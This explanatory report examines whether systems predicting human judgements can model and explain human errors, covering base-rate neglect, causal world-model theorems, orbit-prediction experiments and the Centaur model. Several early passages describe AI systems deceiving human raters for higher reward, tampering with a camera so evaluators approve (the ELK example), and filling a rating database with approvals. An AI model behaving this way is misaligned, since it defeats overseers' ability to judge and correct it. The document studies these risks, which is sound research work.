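# Can an AI that predicts human judgements also model and explain human errors?

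## What is the claim, and what counts as a human error?

Many mistakes in judgement recur in the same form from one person to the next, and psychologists have studied these patterns for half a century. More recently, researchers have fitted machine-learning models to large records of human decisions to predict what people will choose. Other models predict facts and events, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or which side will win a game of chess. A system that predicts both human choices and the facts seems to have what it needs to foresee human mistakes, and perhaps to explain them. Whether it does depends on what "foresee" and "explain" mean, and on what counts as a mistake.

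An outcome predictor is a model, or part of one, that predicts what is true or what will happen. A judgement predictor instead predicts what a person will say, believe or choose. The claim is that a system with good versions of both can find where people go wrong by comparing their predictions. If p(x) is the outcome predictor's answer in case x, and h(x) is the answer the judgement predictor predicts a person will give, then h(x) − p(x) is the direction and size of the expected human error. This estimate is reliable only if p(x) is accurate. On questions where the person is more accurate than the outcome predictor, the difference measures the outcome predictor's error instead.

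This matters for AI because people train and check AI systems with their own judgements. In a common method, human raters score a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that scores well by fooling the raters. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* illustrates this with an imagined model called Alex. Because humans judge badly in systematic ways, deceit would earn Alex a better score in many situations. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems that do safety research. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and optimisation pressure would concentrate the systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A tool that could predict where reviewers go wrong would be very useful here.

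*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a well-known illustration of the two-predictor arrangement, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the security camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. A second model predicts how human evaluators will rate that footage, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine and the evaluators approve even though the diamond is gone. Yet the first model could hardly have predicted the doctored footage without taking the tampering into account, so information about the evaluators' mistake exists somewhere in the system.

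However, the two models' outputs can't be compared directly, because the first model outputs footage and the second outputs approval. A comparison first requires extracting an answer to "is the diamond still there?" from the first model, which Christiano and colleagues presented as an open problem.

### A problem with an agreed answer

A simpler case, where both answers are plain numbers, comes from medicine. One per cent of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. If a woman has cancer, her mammogram has an 80% chance of being positive (the test's sensitivity). If she does not, it still has a 9.6% chance of being positive (the false-positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

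Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Take the probability of having cancer and testing positive, and divide it by the total probability of testing positive:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.10304 ≈ 7.8%

*Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) also presents the calculation as counts of people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer. Healthy women are so numerous that a modest false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true ones.

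The problem goes back to the physician David Eddy, whose *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982) concluded that many physicians make major errors in probabilistic reasoning. His figures differed very slightly from the rounded ones above (a sensitivity of 79.2%, and a correct answer of 7.7%). According to Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, about 95 of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%, which is nearly ten times too high. The evidence for this famous result is weak, because Eddy asked an informal group of doctors whom he did not describe further. Later and more careful studies confirm that most doctors get such problems wrong, but not that they agree so closely on the wrong answer.

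### Four claims of rising strength

"The system can model human error" could mean any of these:

1. The system predicts the wrong answer. Given the mammogram problem and a typical doctor from Eddy's group, it outputs "about 75%".
2. The system represents that answer as wrong. It also has 7.8% as the answer to the same question, and something in it registers that the doctor's figure is too high.
3. The system represents the steps that led to the wrong answer. This takes a model of inference, meaning a representation of how a person gets from evidence to judgement, where a bare record would hold only which judgements follow which evidence.
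4. The system can state those steps to a person, truthfully and in terms the person can follow.

A table of past answers is enough to predict the 75%. Add a pocket calculator and a rule for comparing the two, and the system can also mark the 75% as wrong. Neither addition gets anywhere near the steps, and the way to see this is to change the case. Suppose the prevalence were 10% and everything else stayed the same. The correct answer jumps to about 48%. A doctor who pays no attention to prevalence will still say something near 75%, while a doctor who took it into account and merely slipped in the arithmetic should give a different figure. A system that represents the doctor's steps can predict which of these will happen without having seen any answers to the new version. The table of past answers is no help. So an explanation of an error, as the term is used here, has to give the steps and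 also say what the person would answer if the case were different. (Several procedures lead to a figure between 70% and 80%, which makes the doctors' real steps harder to establish than they look.)

There is also a mathematical reason to keep prediction and explanation apart. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, by Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, considers a buyer who says yes to a car if it has enough of certain features, such as being electric, being white or costing less than a certain amount. The buyer's rule gives each feature a weight of 1 or 0 and compares the total with a threshold. Finding such a rule from the buyer's choices is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. If the weights can be any real numbers, efficient methods exist, and the rule they produce can predict the choices to any desired accuracy, but it may not show which features the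 buyer cares about.

That result rules out any general guarantee that a good predictor of decisions can be converted efficiently into a readable account of them. It is a worst-case result for particular families of rules, so it does not show that the rules people follow are among the hard ones.

### Sharing an error and representing it

Suppose an engineer trains one model only on doctors' answers to problems like Eddy's, and a second on both doctors' answers and biopsy results. When asked what a doctor would say, both models output 75%. When asked how likely the woman is to have cancer, the first model repeats the doctors' error and outputs 75%, while the second outputs 7.8%. Both models predict the doctors' answer, but only the second can be used to identify it as an error, because it represents that answer separately from the likelihood of cancer.

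In the first model, p(x) and h(x) both come out at 75%, so the difference is zero and a user who trusted the method would wrongly conclude that doctors handle mammograms well. The outcome predictor therefore needs a source of truth other than the opinions under test. For the mammogram problem, arithmetic is enough. Other problems require ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, and where the only labels come from people, the labels include people's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the human labellers ever err, training favours a system that copies the error. They use the term "human simulator" for a system that answers with what a person would believe. Such a system might repeat the human error in everything it tells its users, even if another part of it represented the facts correctly.

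### Three standards

An error is a judgement that falls short of some standard, and the standard has to be named each time. In *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) recognise that an error can be demonstrated by comparing the response with either an established fact or an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics.

Even within cancer screening, doctors can make one kind of error without the other. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians estimated how likely various diseases were. For one patient, before any test, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 10%, compared with 0.2% based on the evidence. A doctor who says 10% has the facts wrong but breaks no rule of probability, so only data about patients can show the error. Eddy's doctors had all the facts but combined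 them badly, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

A third standard is the person's own goals. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) covers mistakes such as locking oneself out of the house or losing a game of chess. In its model, a person may confuse the goal with a similar one, plan badly because planning takes time and effort, or plan well but fumble the action. This is a small example of representing steps, since the model has to include where in the process the mistake happened. To apply this standard, an observer needs to know what the person was trying to do, because losing at chess is a mistake only for a player who was trying to win.

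A judgement can break the rules of probability without harming the person's own goals. For example, a doctor may want a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%. If the correct figure is 7.8% but she believes it is 75%, she still makes the right decision by her own standard. If her threshold were 20%, the same error would lead her to order a biopsy she would not have wanted had she calculated correctly. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* describes a more serious case from obstetrics, where a doctor who overestimates the chance of a successful vaginal delivery may fail to see that an immediate caesarean is needed.

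A judgement can depart from the standard without being an error, because the person may have misunderstood the question or the researcher may have misread the answer. Kahneman and Tversky warn both against treating reasonable answers as errors and against finding an excuse for every response. Researchers have long disagreed about how many of the classic biases still count as errors when that warning is taken into account.

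They also ask whether the person accepts the rule that he or she broke. One of them asked squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most said it made no difference. When they heard the argument that a fluke result is less likely in a longer game, nearly all agreed at once that they had been wrong. This is called an error of application, because the players accepted the principle but had failed to see that it applied.

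A card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows a different kind of error. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and people must pick the ones that could refute the rule that a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. Researchers confronted people with the inconsistencies in their answers, but this did little to improve their later performance. Kahneman and Tversky class this as an error of comprehension, where people do not recognise that the logical rule they have broken is valid. A single sentence was enough to correct the squash players, but an accurate account of the mistake might not help people with the card puzzle at all. This difference matters for the claim that a machine could state the steps to a person.

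Eddy's problem seems to contain some of each. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems of this type, two in percentages and two in counts of people. The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with percentages and in 46% with counts. Many of them could evidently do the reasoning when the numbers came as counts, although more than half of the answers in that format were still not correct.

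### Systematic error and noise

A systematic error recurs in the same direction in similar cases, so a model can learn it from data. Noise is variation in judgements of the same case that follows no known pattern. As reported, the errors in Eddy's survey were almost entirely systematic, because nearly all the doctors were wrong by about the same amount. Doctors' answers varied much more in other studies. In *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, Gigerenzer contrasts Eddy's informal survey with the experiments he ran with Hoffrage, where physicians' estimates ranged from 1% to 90%.

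*Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* (Galloway, 2011) gives enough detail to separate the average error from the disagreement among respondents. Galloway gave pathologists in the United Kingdom a nearly identical problem, with a correct answer of 7.5%. The 43 consultants who answered gave figures from 0% to 100%. Their median was 10%, close to correct, but their mean was 29.7%, with a standard deviation of 37.1 percentage points. The average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the answers. Here the first is about 22² and the second about 37², so disagreement among the consultants makes up roughly three quarters of the total.

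A judgement predictor that outputs one typical answer per question would miss many of these consultants' mistakes. It might output the median, 10%, which is close to the correct 7.5%, and so indicate no notable error. Yet 38% of the consultants gave at least double the correct figure, and 33% gave half of it or less. To find those mistakes, the system has to predict the whole spread of answers or use information about the individual doctor.

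Conversely, a group's answers can reveal an error even when no single answer is demonstrably wrong. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment in which people watched an interview with a prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal, and then estimated the attitudes of prison staff in general. Half of the viewers had heard that this guard was typical and half that he was not. The guard's manner swayed both halves almost equally, a mistake that can be seen only by comparing them.

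Whether an error counts as systematic or as noise also depends on what the observer knows. Most of Galloway's consultants answered below 30%, but a second cluster answered between 90% and 100%, which he takes as a hint that some of them were making the same mistake. If a model could predict which doctors would fall in the high cluster, part of what now looks like noise would count as systematic error.

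## Does predicting people well require a model of how they reason?

Suppose a model learned to predict which of Galloway's pathologists would answer above 90%. It might have picked up how those pathologists reason, or only that they tend to have trained at certain hospitals. People who expect the former rely on an argument like this:

1. Human errors are part of what a judgement predictor has to predict.
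2. Those errors have causes, which include the steps people take from evidence to judgement.
3. If the cases vary enough, the cheapest way to predict the errors is to represent their causes.
4. Therefore a judgement predictor that does well on varied enough cases will contain a model of inference.

"Cheapest" here refers to the size of the model and the computation it needs. The mammogram problem shows why premise 3 is attractive. If each of the problem's three figures can take a hundred values, a complete table of one doctor's answers needs a million entries. But if the doctor ignores the prevalence and just reports the sensitivity, one short rule replaces the table, and that rule describes a step in her reasoning.

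### Whether errors have the right kind of causes

Premise 1 holds for any system whose training data include people's mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares a language model's training data to footage from a camera. The "camera" is the whole process by which people write about the world and developers collect the text. The footage includes only mistakes that someone wrote down. Under Premise 1, all a predictor can learn from noise is how wide the spread is.

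Premise 2 is nearly trivial if "causes" means any causes at all, but those causes need not include reasoning from the evidence. A doctor may answer 75% without such reasoning, because she misread the question or remembers the figure from a lecture. A system that represented either cause would explain her error without representing any reasoning from the evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a strong version of these two premises in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He holds that people who rate AI outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Such errors don't average out over many ratings as random ones would, so whatever best predicts the ratings also predicts the mistakes, including the high scores people give to outputs that fool them.

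The essay gives no examples of such errors at that point, but *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about the same passage, gives some from happiness research, which one participant recalls from memory. For instance, people underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. Errors like these are regular, and one sentence can describe each of them. Such a sentence is enough to predict the error, but it doesn't explain how people arrive at it. If Yudkowsky's claim is true, a good predictor will correctly predict people's wrong answers, but the claim doesn't establish whether the predictor represents the steps that lead to them.

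The dialogue also shows that an AI could represent "whatever produces the ratings" in many ways. It might represent it as a person glancing at a few snapshots of the world, as the actual raters in a building, or as the database where software records each thumbs-up. All of these could fit the same training data. The participants care about what a powerful AI would do in each case (for example, it might fill the database with thumbs-up). But the three representations also differ in how much psychology they include, and the database version includes none.

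Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects a system's wrong beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions. This seems to support the case for a model of inference. The same should apply to wrong beliefs about people, but only where they lead to wrong predictions on the training cases. If a predictor gets the doctors' answers right but their steps wrong, training won't correct the steps. Whether such errors are corrected therefore depends a lot on how varied the training cases are.

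### What the world-model theorems prove

Two theorems from Google DeepMind give a precise meaning to "vary enough". In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study systems that make a single decision based on some observations, which covers ordinary prediction tasks. A causal model lists the variables in a situation, which of them directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. Someone with this model can work out what would happen if a person intervened to change one of the variables.

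Richens and Everitt prove that a system's decisions can be enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that bears on its score. Their proof assumes that someone can intervene on the variables in any way, or pick at random between several interventions, and that the system knows what the intervention was and still makes the best possible decision every time, without further training. They mix different interventions in varying proportions until the best decision changes, then calculate the probabilities in the causal model from the proportions at which it changes.

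The theorem comes with several conditions:

- The system's decision must not influence the events that determine its score. A forecaster who only watches meets this condition.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment is set up, since otherwise the system could ignore the environment altogether.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes only finely tuned coincidences.

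An approximate reconstruction is still possible if the system's expected score falls short of the best possible score by at most δ (its regret). The error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To keep judging their risks well without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. The same reasoning applies to a system that predicts doctors. For Eddy's problem, the variables would include the stated prevalence, the doctor's belief about it, whether she uses that belief, and the figure she writes down. All of them affect whether the prediction is correct, so the reconstructed model would contain the steps in her reasoning. For such a system, the theorem would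 establish premise 3.

The theorem applies only to a predictor that stays accurate when someone intervenes on any of these variables, including the ones in the doctor's head. Such a predictor would have to predict her answer after a colleague had convinced her that the disease is common, or after a form had made her write down the prevalence first. A record of answers to printed problems shows at most how answers change with the figures. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that no system can learn a causal model if its training data don't determine which model is correct. In their example, a system with enough samples of two variables X and Y learns how often each combination occurs, but it can't tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X without further assumptions.

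The theorem links robustness to causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that training on human answers produces either. The link is probably a matter of degree, since Richens and Everitt expect systems that are robust to fewer kinds of change to have some causal knowledge too. A predictor that stays accurate when the prevalence rises from 1% to 10% must represent how the doctor's answer depends on the prevalence, but not necessarily how the doctor reasons from one to the other.

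Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. Each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. The agent can receive any goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. (Here δ stands for a rate of failure.) Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, where

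|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle 51 sub-goals yields an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one must handle 101 sub-goals to guarantee the same accuracy.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be to make a transition happen at most k times in n attempts, and the other to make it happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates how likely the transition is. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some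 of their goals.

The paper also contains a discouraging result for predictors, though. If an agent only ever has to reach its goal in the next step, its choices can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. A system that predicts human answers is in much the same position, because it outputs an answer, receives a score and never has to steer events through a long sequence. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor makes each output the best prediction it can, and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. Its outputs do show how likely each human answer is in each case, but those probabilities are not yet a model of inference.

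*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that can handle a narrower range of goals. The first extension matters for predicting people, because their thoughts are hidden from the predictor. But the proof still relies on goals with many steps. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it.

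One variant of the theorem applies more directly to human error. It assumes that the agent does well by the standard of its own beliefs, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, whether true or false. Applied to a person, it could in principle show where she has the facts wrong, as the family physicians did about breast cancer. It would need her choices across a long series of goals, and those choices would have to follow closely from her beliefs. The method is poorly suited to the error of Eddy's doctors, who had the facts right.

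### The orbit experiment

Perhaps ordinary training produces causal models even where no theorem guarantees it. Researchers can test this in cases where they already know the causes, such as planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts its position extremely well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from the force of gravity, and his laws apply to many problems besides orbits.

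Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around suns, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would be next. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

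Vafa and colleagues then tested the network by training it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on the planet. A network that already represented forces should have needed few examples to predict the rest accurately, but this one predicted them poorly. The researchers also used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its outputs followed. The formulas bore no resemblance to Newton's law, and they changed with the sample of solar systems.

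The researchers call the general version of this test an inductive bias probe, and it works for any theory that sorts situations into states. They retrain the network many times on small invented datasets that are consistent with the theory. Each time, they check whether it gives the same output for inputs in the same state and different outputs for inputs in different states. They applied the probe to networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. These networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by what was on the board. Something similar could easily happen with human errors, because two doctors may reach 75% by different reasoning, and distinguishing between them would not help a network that only has to predict the 75%.

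Other evidence from Othello is more favourable. Richens and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a network that had learned to predict legal moves contained a representation of the board, and its predictions changed to match when the experimenters altered that representation. Vafa and colleagues object to merely reading such representations out of a network, since several may be readable at once and the method can't tell which of them the network uses. That objection has less force here because the experimenters also tested the effect of altering the representation. The two findings are compatible if a network can use its representation of the board to predict moves but still fail to build on it when learning something new. This would be a serious limitation for explaining errors, because an explanation has to hold up when the case changes.

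A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the network failed with orbits because of how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its internal representation of the symbols accounted for about 86% of the variance, and circular orbits appeared as fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represented positions this poorly was unlikely to represent the force.

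More data of the same kind seemed unlikely to fix the problem. In simplified tests on wave-shaped data, adding examples helped less and less, while reducing the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with plain numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network now fitted orbits well, but it did so as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to a long run of past positions and continuing the curve. It came to represent forces, as Newton's theory does, only when the researchers limited it to the most recent positions.

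The follow-up weakens any claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, but it also gives a strong reason to doubt premise 3. An ellipse compactly describes and predicts the orbits in the data, yet it contains no causes. On the same task, the network either fitted curves or represented forces, depending on how much of the past it was given. Liu and colleagues describe their restriction as simple and general, which seems fair for physics, where the next position depends only on the current and previous positions. Nobody knows what the equivalent restriction would be for human reasoning, in which a judgement today may depend on something the person read years ago.

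Orbits are also a very narrow kind of data, and a defender of premise 3 can reply that human writing is far more varied. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a very capable language model has to represent much of the world around an author, as well as the author, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They add that representing more of the world brings diminishing returns, so the model will probably represent distant and less relevant things in less detail. If that is right, the same should apply to people's reasoning. A language model would represent the steps behind an error only in as much detail as improves its predictions of text, which may be far less than an explanation needs.

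### Predicting without a model of inference

A predictor can rely on surface regularities that hold in a narrow range of cases instead of a model of inference. If every problem in the training data had a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity near 80%, always answering "75%" would predict Eddy's doctors almost perfectly. With somewhat more varied data, the predictor could learn somewhat better shortcuts. For example, it could learn from Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's experiment that doctors do better when the numbers are given as counts of people, without representing why counts help.

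Hubinger and colleagues list several descriptions of what a language model might be internally, including "a loose collection of heuristics", a simulator of individual humans and a predictive model of the world. They favour the last, and note that any version of the heuristics view must account for fairly complex mechanisms that researchers have already found in such models. It is also uncertain which description fits Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments.

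At the opposite extreme, a perfect simulation of every atom in a doctor's body would predict her answer without using any psychology. It would still predict her answer if someone changed the prevalence, tired her out or gave her a calculator. It could meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, but the causal model that the theorem guarantees would be a model of atoms, with nothing labelled "belief about prevalence". In one sense the simulation would contain her reasoning, because the simulated doctor would go through it, and anyone could run it again to find out what she would say in a different case. But people would still have to work out the steps in her reasoning for themselves, much as they do with the real doctor.

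Nobody can build such a simulation, because it would take far too much computation and nobody could measure a living person's atoms to set it up. Premise 3 is about the most efficient way to predict, so the atomic simulation doesn't refute it. The simulation does show that a model could be accurate under every possible change without describing people in terms of beliefs and reasons. A large neural network trained on human choices could have internal variables that are much coarser than atoms but still don't correspond to anything a psychologist would recognise.

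### When the person has to think for a long time

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued over whether predicting a person who makes plans requires an understanding of planning. Some argue that it does, because physically simulating the person would take too much computation. A good predictor would presumably work out what the person is aiming at and then use its own planning ability to find what she would do. Others reply that people predict one another well enough with models far simpler than a whole brain. A learning system can learn to predict the weather without built-in knowledge of meteorology, so it may also be able to learn to predict planners without built-in planning.

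The answer depends largely on how long the person thinks. For a judgement that takes a minute, recognising patterns may be enough. Someone who works on a problem for two weeks has to decide repeatedly what to think about next, for example how to break a mathematical question into parts. A predictor that is bad at choosing what to think about would need an enormous amount of hardware to match that person's reasoning. Both sides accepted that a system could acquire this ability in training without its designers understanding how it works. They still disagreed about whether the designers need that understanding before relying on the predictions.

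The best-known errors in psychology come from problems that take people a few minutes at most, such as the mammogram problem and the card puzzle. These quick judgements are the easiest to predict without a model of how people reason, so predicting the errors well is weak evidence that a system represents how people think.

Predicting errors in long pieces of reasoning would be much better evidence. If a mathematician gets a problem right, a system can predict her answer by solving the problem with completely different steps. That fails when she gets it wrong, because a correct solution gives a different answer. The system then needs some information about where people make mistakes. A few statistics about common slips might help, but perhaps not much, and Christiano has argued that a model of human imperfection is no simpler than a model of the whole person.

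Yudkowsky's essay suggests that this information is hard to get from text because, in his view, words show only the surface of human thought and most of the rest is missing from every dataset. He thinks imitating people's words will probably not produce a powerful system unless it contains "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". MIRI published this as part of an argument about how dangerous such systems would be, and he offers no experiment to support it. If he is right, weaker predictors could match many human answers without the model of how people reason that stronger ones would have.

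A predictor that does use its own planning ability can also fail in a way that its past accuracy doesn't reveal. It may be excellent at finding plans but mediocre at working out what people want. In familiar situations, it guesses their goals correctly and its predictions are right. In a new situation, it may guess the wrong goal and output a competent plan for something the person wasn't trying to do.

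## How well do machines predict human judgements, including the mistaken ones?

Galloway's pathologists disagreed so widely that any single prediction would have mispredicted most of their judgements. Evaluating a judgement predictor first requires knowing the lowest error it could achieve.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a score that takes this limit into account. They call it completeness:

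completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_naive is the average error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. E_model is the average error of the theory being tested, and E_best is the error of the best possible rule that uses the same information. E_best is above zero whenever people give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated E_best with a table that predicts the typical past answer to each question. This works if the data include many answers to each question.

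In one of their datasets, 179 students in Zurich considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible payouts, and stated the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each lottery. The naive rule, that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed, allows for people who distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Its error was 67.38, and the table's was 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or about 95%. The completeness of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, was only 11%.

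No formula that uses only the payouts and their probabilities could predict much better than prospect theory on these lotteries. A much better prediction would need information about the individual, such as how they valued other lotteries.

However, a model can score highly without explaining the judgements it predicts. The table scores 100% by definition, although it contains only past answers. A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a theory fits invented data. If the theory fits invented data too, its fit to real people is less impressive. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that gives a theory a lower score if many of its possible settings fit badly, even when the best one fits well.

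Completeness varies a lot between tasks. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several where economic models are nearly complete, including choices between simple lotteries and average rates of cooperation in a repeated game. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied how people play an unfamiliar game for the first time. In their model, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others think further ahead. The model was 97% complete for games in which one action was by far the best reply to random play, but only 67% to 68% complete for two other sets of games.

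Existing theories did poorly on a task where the human error is clear. People who try to imitate a fair coin tend to follow a run of heads with tails, because they expect the coin to correct itself. Fudenberg and colleagues collected almost 22,000 imitated sequences of eight flips and tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. No prediction of a real coin can beat a constant guess of 50%, so any improvement on that guess comes from predicting the human error. The better of two established theories got the direction of the error right but was only 24% complete, meaning it missed about three quarters of what is predictable about the error.

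### Whether two systems make the same mistakes

An average score doesn't show whether a model and a person go wrong on the same cases. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare three measures that do more. The oldest, error consistency, asks how often two systems are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

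error consistency = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Suppose a student and a model each get 80 out of 100 multiple-choice questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement, p_exp, is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement, p_obs, is 0.84 and the error consistency is 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

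Two systems can fail on the same question in different ways. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one system mistakes bears for cats and another mistakes them for books. Their first new measure, misclassification agreement, applies the same formula only to the questions both systems get wrong, and counts how often they choose the same wrong answer. If the student and the model choose the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12 questions they both get wrong, and the calculated chance agreement is 0.25, the score is (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.67.

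Their second new measure, class-level error similarity, compares the overall pattern of mistakes. For each correct answer, it measures how much two systems differ in their spread of wrong answers. The systems need not have seen the same cases, so a researcher could compare a model with old medical records that give only totals. But two systems could match in their totals and still disagree about most individual patients.

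Xu and colleagues applied these measures to image and video recognition. Where they had human answers, pairs of people and pairs of models both tended to make more similar mistakes than a person and a model did. The models had learned from correct labels, so in this report's terms they are outcome predictors. Their mistakes are a poor guide to human ones, and a system meant to predict human mistakes probably has to learn from human answers.

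### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on human answers from a wide range of psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers wrote out each person's session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and any feedback. They trained the model to predict only the choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

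The researchers scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower averages are better. On people whose data was not used in training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

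The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Researchers usually fit such a model to one person and test it on that person's other choices, but here they tested it on people whose choices weren't used to fit it.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments absent from its training data, Psych-101. One was a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another, people chose repeatedly between three slot machines, while the closest training experiments had two. Centaur scored 0.51 and 0.42 on these, against 0.63 and 0.62 for Llama (lower scores are better). The hardest test used logic problems based on the American law school entrance exam, and Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur scored 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92, but it still typically assigned a probability of only about 19% to the person's actual answer.

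These results are good evidence that training on human choices makes models better at predicting them, and that some of the improvement carries over to new tasks. They are weaker evidence about mistakes, because the scores average over every choice, right or wrong, and many of the experiments have no right answer. In one, people decide which of three objects is the odd one out. When people mostly answer a question correctly, a model can score well by answering correctly itself. Chess allows a cleaner test because strong chess programs can mark each human move as good or bad.

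### What the critics of Centaur found

Centaur normally predicts a person's next choice from everything they have done so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked whether it could also simulate a participant from start to finish, using only its own earlier choices. They explain the difference with a gambling task in which one of two options pays off more often until, without warning, the odds reverse. A model that always predicts "same as last time" is right on nearly every trial, since people rarely switch. But if it plays the game itself, it keeps choosing the same option indefinitely, even after the odds have turned against it.

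On this task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but behaved less naturally when it played. In some runs it never adapted to the reversal. The choices in the prediction test came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people, so this test alone doesn't show that Centaur fails to match human data. In the horizon task, which did use human data, people choose between two options either once or six times, and they explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but in its own play it did not explore more when it had more choices left.

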